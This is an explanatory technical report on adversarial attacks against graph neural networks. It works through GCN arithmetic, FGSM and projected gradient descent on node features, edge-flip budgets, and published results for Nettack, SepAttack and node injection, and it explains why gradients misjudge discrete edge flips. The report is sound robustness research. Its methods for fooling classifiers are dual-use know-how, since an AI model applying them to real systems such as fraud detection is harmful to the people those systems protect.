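# Gradient-based attacks on graph neural networks: continuous node features and discrete edges

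## Graph neural networks and what an attacker may change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the members, or nodes, of a network, such as papers that cite one another, customers who trade, or users who follow other users. It takes two inputs, a table of node attributes and a record of which pairs of nodes share an edge. The model repeatedly combines each node's attributes with those of its neighbours. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to either input that makes a prediction wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers to evade a credit-scoring system.

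Many attacks use a gradient to choose what to change. The gradient measures how fast the model's error grows as each input changes. The method comes from work on images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. Some node attributes can also change by small amounts, but an edge is either present or absent.

### From a citation graph to a prediction

Citation networks are the usual test bed. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses three, in which each node is a document, and treats citations as undirected edges. Each document has a class label and a bag-of-words feature vector that records the words in it. Cora, one of the three, has 2,708 documents, 5,429 links, 1,433 features and seven classes.

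Two matrices describe the graph, apart from its node labels. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of attributes per node. In node classification, the model learns from the labels of a few nodes (Kipf and Welling used 20 per class) and predicts the labels of the others.

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard simple GNN. In its two-layer form it computes

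Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W1 ) W2 ).

The model learns the weight tables W1 and W2 in training. Multiplying by Â sums each node's row with those of its neighbours, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Â is a rescaled version of A. Kipf and Welling first join every node to itself with a self-loop, so that its own attributes count, and then divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees:

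Â_ij = (A + I)_ij / √(d_i d_j),

where I is the identity matrix and d_i is the number of edges at node i, self-loop included. This is degree normalisation. An edge between two sparsely connected papers carries more weight than an edge between two heavily cited ones.

In a graph of three papers, let a cite b and b cite c, and let the vocabulary have two words. Papers a and b contain only the first word and c only the second, so the rows of X are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With self-loops, the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, so the row of Â for a is (0.500, 0.408, 0) and the row for b is (0.408, 0.333, 0.408). To keep the arithmetic short, let W1 be the identity and let W2 triple the second column.

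After the first layer, a has the features 0.500 × (1, 0) + 0.408 × (1, 0) = (0.908, 0). The same rule gives b the features (0.742, 0.408). Neither row has a negative entry, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The second layer gives a the sum 0.500 × (0.908, 0) + 0.408 × (0.742, 0.408) = (0.757, 0.167), which W2 turns into the scores 0.757 and 0.500. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.564 and 0.436. If a belongs to the first class, the model classifies it correctly by a small margin.

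The second word reached a from c, two steps away. An attacker can therefore shift the prediction for a without changing a. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) call this an influencer attack, and they call a change to the target node itself a direct attack.

### Margin, loss and gradient

The margin of a node is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies the node when the margin is below zero. Node a has a margin of 0.757 − 0.500 = 0.257. Some papers compute the margin from probabilities instead, which gives 0.128 here but doesn't change the sign.

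The margin depends on which class comes second. Training usually adjusts the weights to minimise a smoother quantity, the cross-entropy loss. For one node, this is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and for a it is 0.573. In the simplest case, an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss, which requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step attack of this kind on image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each input value by the same small amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.

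In the example, a's score for the second class is half of c's second attribute. Raising that attribute from 1 to 1.1 lowers the margin by 0.05, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the attribute is about 0.22. An attacker who computes this gradient for every entry of X knows which entries to change and whether to raise or lower them.

Now insert an edge between a and c. All three degrees become 3 and every entry of Â becomes one third.

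| | Edges a–b and b–c | After inserting a–c |
|---|---|---|
| Row of Â for a | 0.500, 0.408, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Scores of a | 0.757, 0.500 | 0.667, 1.000 |
| Margin of a | 0.257 | −0.333 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.564 | 0.417 |
| Loss at a | 0.573 | 0.874 |

A single edge flip (inserting an absent edge or deleting a present one) has caused node a to be misclassified. It also changed five of the six distinct entries of Â, because the normalisation uses the degrees of both endpoints. A change to X leaves Â unchanged.

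A gradient with respect to an edge does exist. The GCN formula works just as well if an entry of A is 0.3, and Kipf and Welling allow weighted edges. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, write that the discreteness of graphs prevents the direct computation of derivatives with respect to A, but their own account of an earlier attack uses one. It estimates the effect of a flip as

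ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂A_ij) × ΔA_ij,

with ΔA_ij equal to +1 for an insertion and −1 for a deletion. So the attacker can compute the derivative. The trouble is that no permitted graph lies a small step away, and the attacker has to stretch an estimate made for tiny changes over a whole unit. How much accuracy this costs is in dispute.

### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model is trained, and the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the weights adapt to the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to optimise because every candidate change implies a new round of training, which nests one optimisation problem inside another.

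Researchers disagree about which setting deserves study. Zügner and colleagues consider evasion unrealistic for node classification, because models are usually trained on the same graph that contains the test nodes, so changing the graph also changes the training data. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, study evasion but train on only part of the graph and attack nodes outside that part, because a model trained on the whole clean graph could be perfectly robust just by memorising it.

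The choice between evasion and poisoning may affect the damage less than the argument suggests. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments under one protocol for *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. On Cora, with a budget of one change, Zügner and colleagues' attack Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the target nodes by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. All the target nodes had been classified correctly before the attack.

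Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients directly. A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model, so the attacker trains a substitute (a surrogate model) and attacks that, hoping the same changes will also work against the real model. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, point out that the gray-box setting fits citation networks well, because links, texts and topics are public while the model may be a trade secret. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels, though in Jin and colleagues' definition the attacker can still query the model for its outputs.

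Zügner and colleagues' substitute is a GCN without the ReLU, which collapses to Â²XW with a single weight matrix W. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) prefer the white-box setting because it shows the worst case, which a defender needs to know. Gradients are also easier to judge in this setting. A gray-box attack may fail because the gradient poorly predicted how changes would affect the substitute or because the substitute was a poor copy of the target model, and one cannot tell which from the failure alone.

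### Two budgets and the sets they allow

Without a limit an attacker could simply replace the graph, so every study sets a budget. There are two main kinds.

One limit is a cap on size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which studies images, fixes a set of allowed perturbations around each input, mainly one that lets every coordinate move by at most ε. Applied to real-valued features with ε = 0.1, this lets an entry of 0.3 end anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The allowed matrices form a solid box around X. The straight line between any two of them stays inside the box, and an attacker who overshoots can return by trimming each entry separately. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates small gradient steps with such corrections, relies on this. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural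 Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) instead caps the sum of the squared changes to X, so its allowed set is a solid ball.

The other budget limits the number of edge flips. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives each pair of nodes a binary variable, 1 for a flip and 0 for none, and caps the sum at Δ. (The paper writes this cap as ε, which this report uses for limits on size.) A graph with N nodes has N(N−1)/2 such variables. If each variable is an axis, the possible graphs are the corners of a cube with that many dimensions, and the allowed graphs are the corners within Δ flips of A. These corners are isolated points, since there is no graph between one with a given edge and the same graph without it.

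Cora-ML, a citation network that Zügner and colleagues use, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. It has 3,946,645 possible edge flips, about 99.8% of them insertions, because very few pairs of papers cite each other. There are about 2.5 × 10^59 ways to choose ten flips. An attacker who targets one node and flips only that node's own edges has 2,809 candidate flips, which still gives about 8 × 10^27 sets of ten. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise describes the search space for a single target as roughly the number of ways to choose Δ of the n nodes.

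Edges and features differ in how an attacker can change them, even when their numbers are similar. Cora's feature matrix has about 3.9 million entries, and its nodes form about 3.7 million pairs. If the features can vary continuously within a range, one gradient computation gives a usable direction for all 3.9 million entries at once. Edges are discrete, so an attacker has to choose whole flips, and the value of one flip can depend on which others are made with it.

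Researchers choose the size of Δ by convention. Zügner and colleagues set it to the target's degree plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues set it to a fixed fraction of the number of edges that touch the attacked nodes. Some studies also add rules to keep the changes inconspicuous. Zügner and colleagues accept only flips that preserve the overall degree distribution, and only new words that plausibly go with those already in the document. Such rules remove points from the allowed set but don't fill the gaps between points.

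If the node features X must stay binary, the set of allowed values is also discrete. Mafi and colleagues limit the number of flips for binary features and the size of the change for real-valued ones. They treat Cora-ML's features as real-valued, while Zügner and colleagues treat them as binary.

The other complication is how to weigh feature changes against edge changes when one budget covers both matrices. Zügner and colleagues add up the absolute changes in X and A, which amounts to counting changes when the entries are zeros and ones. Ngo and colleagues keep that sum but define features as real numbers, so a hundred feature changes of 0.01 use as much of the budget as one edge. Jin and colleagues count changed entries, so a feature change of any size uses as much of the budget as an edge.

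### The claim and its two readings

Some researchers claim that gradient-based attacks work well on node features but less well on edges. Zügner and colleagues made an early version of this claim in 2018, writing that gradient methods do not suit discrete data. Akhondzadeh and colleagues put it more strongly, saying that treating discrete edges as continuous values yields "solutions far from optimal". Xu and colleagues defend this approach and report that it outperformed the best earlier attacks.

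All of that concerns the search for attacks. On this reading, the claim is that gradients find good edge attacks less reliably than good feature attacks, where each attack is judged against the best one available within the same allowed set.

The claim can also mean that edge attacks do less harm. This reading compares the damage possible within two allowed sets, and it needs a way to match Δ edge flips to a feature change of size ε. Ma and colleagues hold the opposite view, that structural poisoning has proven more effective than feature poisoning.

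Neither reading implies the other. A gradient-based attack could choose ten edge flips that are far less damaging than the best ten but still cause more wrong predictions than the best feature change allowed by the feature budget.

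## How projected gradient descent attacks real-valued features

The claim that gradients work poorly for attacking edges rests on a comparison with features. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) describes PGD as powerful in continuous spaces, such as node features, but of limited success on edges because they are discrete. Dang and colleagues, who attack only edges, treat the feature version as a simple extension that bounds the size of the change and then follows the gradient. They consider it less practical because a fraudster can fake transactions more easily than a user's age. Both descriptions assume real-valued features. This section makes the same assumption for now, although many standard datasets have binary features.

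### One step, then many

FGSM changes the whole feature matrix at once:

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇L).

Here ∇L is a table with one gradient for each entry of X.

In the earlier graph of three papers, the model classified paper a correctly with a margin of 0.257. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. The margin of a falls if a or b has less of the first word or more of the second. The attacker can't lower the margin by changing paper c, because its first entry is already 0 and its second already 1. One FGSM step changes the rows of a and b from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). The margin drops by 0.303 to −0.046, and the model misclassifies a.

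PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

X(t+1) = Π( X(t) + α · sign(∇L(X(t))) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the allowed set. The attacker starts from X, or from a random point in the allowed set, and repeats the update a fixed number of times. The steps have to be long enough, taken together, to reach the boundary: with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.025, an entry needs four steps to get from its original value to its limit. Any further steps are for revising the attack.

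Projection onto a box clips each entry separately so that it stays within ε of its original value and inside its legal range. To project onto a Euclidean ball of radius r, the attacker computes the length of the change to the whole matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and, if this exceeds r, multiplies every entry of the change by r divided by the length. For example, a change of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so projection onto a ball of radius 0.25 gives (0.15, 0.20), which points in the same direction. Projection onto a box with ε = 0.25 gives (0.25, 0.25), which points in a different direction.

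Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that both projections have closed formulas, so they take almost no computation. To match the shape of the set, the gradient step usually uses the sign of the gradient for a box and the gradient divided by its length for a ball. In one set of experiments with a ball of radius 10, Mafi and colleagues took 40 steps of length 0.5 from each of five random starts, enough to travel twice the radius.

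PGD can do this because every point on its path is a legal input. The loss measured after each step is therefore the loss of a usable attack, so the attacker can stop anywhere and keep the best point so far. Small steps also keep the gradient's linear estimate of the loss accurate. Where the loss is smooth, the error of this estimate shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

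Later steps can also undo earlier mistakes. An entry that went up at step 3 can come down at step 10 if its gradient has changed sign. This seems to matter in practice. In image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that followed only that gradient would have missed them.

### Why a GCN is easy to attack through X

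Zügner and colleagues point out that attacks on X are much easier to compute than attacks on A in their surrogate, the GCN without the ReLU, whose scores are Â²XW. Fix a target node v, its correct class c and the strongest rival class c′. If the attacker changes feature i of node u by an amount δ, the rival's score gains on the correct one by exactly

δ · [Â²]_vu · (W_ic′ − W_ic).

The middle factor is the influence of node u on the target over two rounds of averaging. The last factor is how much more feature i counts towards the rival class than towards the correct one. Neither depends on X, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a change of any size, and the effects of separate changes add up. For a given rival class, the best attack within a box is therefore a single FGSM step on the margin. With seven classes, the attacker can try all six rivals and keep the most damaging result. Edge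 attacks have no equally simple solution, because flipping an edge changes Â, which the model applies twice.

Logistic regression is linear before its final squashing function, so FGSM can find the worst perturbation in one step when each feature can change by at most a fixed amount. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had a 99% error rate when FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

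The ReLU makes the scores piecewise linear in X. At each node, each hidden unit is either on or off, and the scores stay linear until a unit switches, which changes the slope. No unit switched in the three-paper example, so the gradient predicted the new margin exactly.

Large steps can cross many such boundaries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the success of FGSM to networks being nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that normal inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions, with more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still worked, but the finding is a good reason to recompute the gradient after each step, as PGD does.

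### Many small changes against a few large ones

Suppose that a node has 1,000 features, that the difference in weight between the rival and the correct class averages 0.05 in absolute value, and that the node's influence on the target is 0.25. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the margin by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25.

Changing a single feature by a full unit shifts the score by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 on average, so the attacker needs 100 such changes to have the same effect. The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: when each feature can change by at most a fixed ε, the effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of features.

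The figure of 100 somewhat overstates the advantage of small changes, because an attacker limited to whole units would pick the features with the largest weights. If the absolute weights follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, changing the top 21 is enough, provided that each can move in the harmful direction.

The relative size of the two attacks depends on how it is measured. A thousand changes of 0.1 and a hundred changes of 1 both add up to 100, but their Euclidean lengths are about 3.2 and 10. A Euclidean budget therefore strongly favours spreading the change over many feature values.

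### A formula in place of the search

If the linear model were the whole story, nobody would need PGD for features. Mafi and colleagues take this idea furthest. They look for the feature change ΔX that moves the scores of the whole graph as far as possible,

maximise ‖Â^L ΔX W‖² subject to ‖ΔX‖² ≤ γ,

where L is the number of layers, W is the product of the layers' weight matrices, the first norm is the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) and the second is the Euclidean length. The solution is

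ΔX* = √γ · v wᵀ.

The vector v has one entry per node, proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting its self-loop. The vector w has one entry per feature. Both are unit vectors.

The derivation splits any ΔX into patterns across the nodes, the eigenvectors of Â. Multiplying by Â rescales each pattern by its eigenvalue. In a connected graph the largest eigenvalue is 1, and its pattern is proportional to the square root of each node's degree. This pattern passes through any number of layers undiminished while the others shrink. Splitting the budget among patterns can't do better than putting all of it into this one, so v is this pattern. By the same reasoning, w is the direction in feature space that W stretches most, its top singular vector. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle, because v depends only on the graph and w only on the weights. A node with degree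 16 therefore receives twice the change of a node with degree 4, regardless of the weights.

The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs no gradients. It does run the model on both ΔX* and −ΔX* and keeps the more damaging one, because the two have different effects under the ReLU.

The formula is optimal only for its own problem. Its objective rewards any change in the scores, including changes for nodes that the model already misclassifies and changes that favor the correct class. An attack on the real model can also exceed the linear optimum, although Mafi and colleagues argue that it can't because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. For example, if an isolated node has one feature x and the model adds two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the output is |x|, which an attacker can change. Without the ReLUs, the output is always zero, so no attack can change it.

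Mafi and colleagues tested the attack on a two-layer GCN and four citation networks, two with continuous features and two with binary ones. For binary features, a set of k flips has a squared length of k, so the Euclidean budget contains every legal attack and many illegal ones. When attacking single nodes, they turn the formula into legal flips by scoring each entry and taking the highest. Their attacks on the whole graph instead use fractional changes on all four datasets, with a Euclidean length of 10, the same as 100 flips. Spread evenly over Cora, that would be about 0.005 per entry. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The one-step attack is the version of FGSM for a Euclidean ball.

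| Dataset | Features | Accuracy before attack (%) | SepAttack | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | binary | 82.6 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | binary | 74.6 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 85.5 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | continuous | 86.1 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did the most damage on all four datasets, lowering accuracy by 6 to 20 points more than the formula did. On CiteSeer and PubMed, even a single gradient step beat the formula. The linear account explains why a GCN is easy to attack through X, but because of the ReLU and the choice of objective, a search can find stronger attacks than the formula gives.

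The degree pattern also matters less than the principle implies. When Mafi and colleagues replaced v with random numbers, the damage on Cora-ML fell from 57.4 points to 11.2. Random numbers have mixed signs, though, so the changes to neighbouring nodes partly cancel. Giving every node the same change along w reduced the damage by only 3 to 10 points across the datasets. Most of the benefit seems to come from pushing all nodes in the same direction.

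SepAttack compares more favourably with Nettack. With five word flips on the target node, it succeeded against 23.0% of targets on Cora and 19.5% on CiteSeer, compared with 19.5% and 10.5% for Nettack. On Cora it took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack. The difference in success rate more likely comes from Nettack's separately trained surrogate or its restrictions on new words than from better optimisation, because both methods rank the target's features by the same quantity on the linear model.

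SepAttack also transfers well between models when features are continuous. Changes computed on a GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other GNN architectures as to the GCN itself. On Cora and CiteSeer, whose features are binary, the range was 20% to 73%, compared with 64% to 92% for PGD. Mafi and colleagues attribute the difference between continuous and binary features to w, which different architectures seem to share on the continuous datasets but not on the binary ones.

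They also trained GCNs to keep their outputs stable under ±ΔX*. This raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. They did not test the defence against attacks that adapt to it. The undefended Cora accuracy of 16.0% is odd because the same attack with the same budget left 65.4% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments use different training splits and may also scale the features differently. Whatever the cause, a Euclidean budget of 10 does not always do the same amount of damage.

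### Where feature PGD falls short

PGD doesn't always find the strongest attack. On three small networks of university web pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes, SepAttack made the GCN misclassify more nodes on average than PGD did with the same budget. On the Wisconsin network, the rates were 73.7% for SepAttack and 65.9% for PGD. SepAttack's perturbations were also available to PGD, so PGD must have missed a better attack in at least some runs. PGD's results also varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 10 to 22 points on two of the three networks. The theorem doesn't cover these graphs, because their adjacency matrices have a spectral radius above 2 and the proof needs 1.

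This difficulty arises because the loss is not concave in X. It can have many local maxima, and following the gradient leads only to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues examined this for image classifiers by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The runs ended at maxima that lay far apart but had very similar losses, so it hardly mattered which one PGD found. The researchers could not rule out rare maxima with much higher losses. The university networks give reason to doubt that the result carries over to graphs, where one perturbation has to fool many connected nodes at once.

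A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack can succeed, so a guaranteed lower bound on a node's margin is also useful. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses a convex relaxation to compute such a bound over all allowed changes to binary node attributes. The true worst-case margin lies between this bound and the lowest margin that any attack reaches.

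Another weakness lies in the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where z are the scores, p the probabilities, y the correct class, and the sum runs over the other classes. When the model is confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0 and the whole gradient fades. With two classes it is the gradient of the rival's lead multiplied by 1 − p_y. That factor is 0.44 for paper a, but 0.00005 for a node with a margin of 10. Taking the sign, or dividing by the length, restores the size of the step until rounding turns the gradient into exact zeros. Croce and Hein found an image classifier for which this happened in almost every coordinate. PGD barely worked against it, yet dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much stronger.

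They also blame the fixed step size and propose a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls. In their tests on 43 image classifiers with box budgets, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with a margin loss (the margin with its sign reversed). Adapting the step size lowered each figure by about one point. With Euclidean budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

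Unlike an attack on a single image, an attack on a whole graph targets many predictions at once. Cross-entropy keeps growing after a node's prediction has flipped, so an attacker who maximises the average loss can waste perturbations on nodes that the model already misclassifies. When Geisler and colleagues attacked the edges of PubMed, the loss rose but the accuracy hardly fell. They recommend the hyperbolic tangent of the margin loss, which flattens out for nodes far from the decision boundary on either side. The same reasoning applies to a Euclidean feature budget that all nodes share. A box constraint limits each entry separately, so the entries don't compete for a shared budget, but one entry can still affect several nodes and the attacker has to choose which of them to harm.

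In *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, Jain and Dutta (2024) compared losses directly on node features. Their attacker leaves the existing nodes unchanged and adds up to 200 new ones with up to 500 edges, then optimises the new nodes' features within a fixed range for 1,000 steps. They computed the attack on one GCN and tested it on another. The table gives accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

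| What the attacker optimises | Step | Cora (%) | CiteSeer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | sign | 33.2 | 21.4 |
| Margin loss | sign | 32.7 | 20.2 |
| Margin loss, with a penalty for staying similar to the start | sign | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Dissimilarity to the start only | sign | 52.1 | 31.4 |
| Cross-entropy | gradient divided by its length | 26.1 | 18.0 |

Jain and Dutta motivate the margin loss by saying that cross-entropy ignores the other classes. Croce and Hein's formula shows otherwise, since each rival enters with its own probability, and the switch gained only half a point on Cora. The penalty did far more there. It uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way, and it pushes the attack away from its random starting point before the margin loss takes over. On Cora it removed another 12 points, but on CiteSeer less than one. (The description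 is not entirely consistent. The text compares features while the formula compares the model's outputs, and the penalty lasts for either two thirds or three quarters of the steps.)

Changing only the step rule lowered accuracy on Cora by 7 points, with the same set of allowed features. Plain PGD had evidently missed much stronger attacks, though some of the gain may come from better transfer between the two GCNs. A continuous feature space makes the search easier but doesn't guarantee that it finds the best attack.

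The same algorithm also decides where to attach the new nodes. To do this, Jain and Dutta take a single gradient step on the new part of the adjacency matrix, keep the largest entries and round them to zeros and ones. They stop after one step because the adjacency matrix cannot take continuous values, and they report that more steps made no significant difference.

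## The case that gradients mislead on edges

PGD works on features because the attacker can make each step short enough for the gradient to describe it well. An edge flip always has length one. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, turn this difference into a short proof. Inserting edge k changes the attacker's objective L by

L(A + e_k) − L(A) = ∂L/∂A_k + R_k,

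where e_k is a matrix with a 1 for that edge and 0 elsewhere, and R_k is whatever the gradient leaves out. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder shrinks faster than the gradient term as the step gets shorter. With a continuous input, an attacker can therefore always find a step short enough to raise the objective, unless the gradient is zero. With a whole edge, nothing keeps R_k small, and the flip with the largest gradient may even lower the objective.

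The proof shows that there is no guarantee, but it doesn't show that the remainder is large in practice. In the graph of three papers, inserting the edge between a and c lowered the margin of a by 0.59. In the original graph, the slope of that margin with respect to the edge's weight is −1.57. So the gradient has the right sign, but the drop it predicts is more than two and a half times the actual one.

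### Why the slope changes along the way

Gradients can mislead on edges partly because a two-layer GCN multiplies by Â twice, so its scores contain products of edge weights. Suppose two nodes u and v have self-loops and are joined only by an edge of weight a, and ignore the normalisation. After two rounds of summing, the result at u is (1 + a²) times u's value plus 2a times v's value. The a² term comes from the route from u to v and back. Its slope is zero at a = 0, so the gradient there does not reflect the term's increase from 0 to 1 when the edge is inserted.

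Degree normalisation bends the curve even in a single layer, because the new edge's weight also appears in the degrees by which the model divides. The curve bends more for nodes with fewer existing edges. A new edge doubles the degree of a node that had only its self-loop, but raises a degree of 10 by only 10%.

Changing X causes neither effect.

### An edge whose gradient has the wrong sign

Consider one GCN layer and a target node with value 1 and only a self-loop. A candidate neighbour has value 2.5 and degree 8, self-loop included. If an edge of weight a joins them, the target's output is

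1/(1 + a) + 2.5a / √((1 + a)(8 + a)).

| Edge weight a | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.116 |
| 0.15 | 0.992 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 1.017 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 1.089 | 0.159 |

The slope is negative at the original graph, so an attacker who uses the gradient to raise the output would reject this edge. But inserting the edge raises the output by 0.089. As the edge's weight increases, the output falls until the weight reaches about 0.15, returns to its starting value at about a third, and keeps rising.

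The error comes from two opposing effects. The new edge dilutes the target's own value, and it brings in the neighbour's. The dilution is −1 according to the gradient, but adding the whole edge gives only −0.5. The neighbour's contribution is +0.884 according to the gradient and +0.589 for the whole edge. Because the gradient doubles the dilution but inflates the contribution by only half, the sum of the two effects comes out negative when the actual change is positive.

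With the same degrees, the gradient has the wrong sign for any neighbour value between about 2.12 and 2.83, so the error doesn't depend on a finely tuned value. Below that range the edge does lower the output, and above it the gradient is positive.

Such errors also occur in trained models. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for individual entries of A, and in two panels even the signs disagreed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for more cases in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML by sampling possible edges of one node at a time. They found several wrong signs for every node, with both a margin-based loss and cross-entropy. They don't report what share of flips had the wrong sign, and it could be small because each node has 2,809 possible edges.

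### Insertions that look better than deletions

Gradients can also mislead when every sign is right. Some GNNs take a plain average over a node and its neighbours. Suppose the target node has value 1 and its only neighbour has value 2, so the target's output is 1.5. The attacker wants to lower that output by flipping one edge.

| Flip | Change according to the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
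| Insert an edge to a node with value 0.7 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Delete the edge to the neighbour with value 2 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

An attacker who follows the gradient inserts the edge and gets about half the effect of the deletion.

If a node averages n values with mean m, inserting a value x changes the mean by (x − m)/(n + 1), and deleting a value x changes it by (m − x)/(n − 1). The gradient has n in the denominator in both cases, so it overstates every insertion by a factor of (n + 1)/n and gives only (n − 1)/n of the true change for every deletion. It always has the right sign, and it correctly ranks the insertions at one node among themselves, and likewise the deletions. Its ranking can be wrong only when the attacker compares an insertion with a deletion, or flips at different nodes.

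In the example, where n = 2, the gradient is biased towards insertions by a factor of three. For a node with ten neighbours the factor is only 1.2, so an insertion can be wrongly ranked above a deletion only if their gradient scores are close. This error mostly affects nodes with few neighbours, though citation networks have many such nodes.

Gradient-based attacks do insert far more edges than they delete. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain this with a node that has n₁ neighbours in its own class and a smaller number n₂ in another. Its confidence in its own class is the share n₁/(n₁ + n₂). An attacker can lower the share by a small amount δ of edge weight, either by adding it towards the other class or by taking it from an edge within the class. The two results differ by

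δ(n₂ − n₁ + δ) / ((n₁ + n₂)² − δ²),

which is negative for small δ, so adding lowers the confidence more. They conclude that gradient-based attackers will mostly add edges between classes. One such attacker is Metattack, which computes gradients through the training of the model and flips one edge at a time.

Setting δ = 1 in the same formula gives the effect of flipping a whole edge. Inserting is better than deleting when the node's own class leads by more than one neighbour, and equally good when it leads by exactly one. For example, with three neighbours in the node's own class and two outside it, the gradients are −0.12 for the insertion and −0.08 for the deletion, but either flip lowers the own-class share from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model, the gradient exaggerates the advantage of inserting but never leads to the worse choice. A strong preference for insertions therefore does not by itself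 show that the attack has gone wrong.

### Flips that work only together

Suppose a ReLU unit's input is −1.5 and each of two absent edges would raise it by 1. The unit's output is zero and stays zero if the attacker inserts only one edge, because the input reaches only −0.5. Inserting both edges raises the input to 0.5, and the output is then also 0.5. The gradient is zero for both edges at the start and remains zero after the first insertion, so recomputing it doesn't help.

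Products of edge weights create similar cases without any ReLU. A distant node w can influence the target u through an intermediate node v only if the edges u–v and v–w both exist. If both are missing, this route adds nothing to either edge's gradient or to the effect of flipping either edge alone. Recomputing the gradients does help here, because the gradient for v–w includes the route once the attacker has inserted u–v, but the attacker needs another reason to insert u–v first.

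Interactions between flips are a weaker argument against gradients than the other two examples, because even an attacker who knew the exact effect of every single flip would miss the pair at the ReLU. Features have the same problem, since a unit that is switched off passes no gradient back to X either. But a feature attacker can move many entries at once and start from a random point, where other units may be on. Around every node they examined, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found pairs of edge flips whose joint effect was the opposite of their separate effects.

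### Scoring every flip exactly

If the gradient estimates the effect of a flip badly, an attacker can compute the effect itself. The obstacle is the number of flips, and Nettack gets round it by using the surrogate without the ReLU, whose scores are Â²XW. When only edges change, XW is constant, so Nettack needs only the target's row of Â². Each entry of that matrix has the form

[Â²]_uv = (1/√(d_u d_v)) Σ_k ã_uk ã_kv / d_k,

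where ã is the adjacency matrix with self-loops. Every term in the sum is a two-step route from u to v through some node k.

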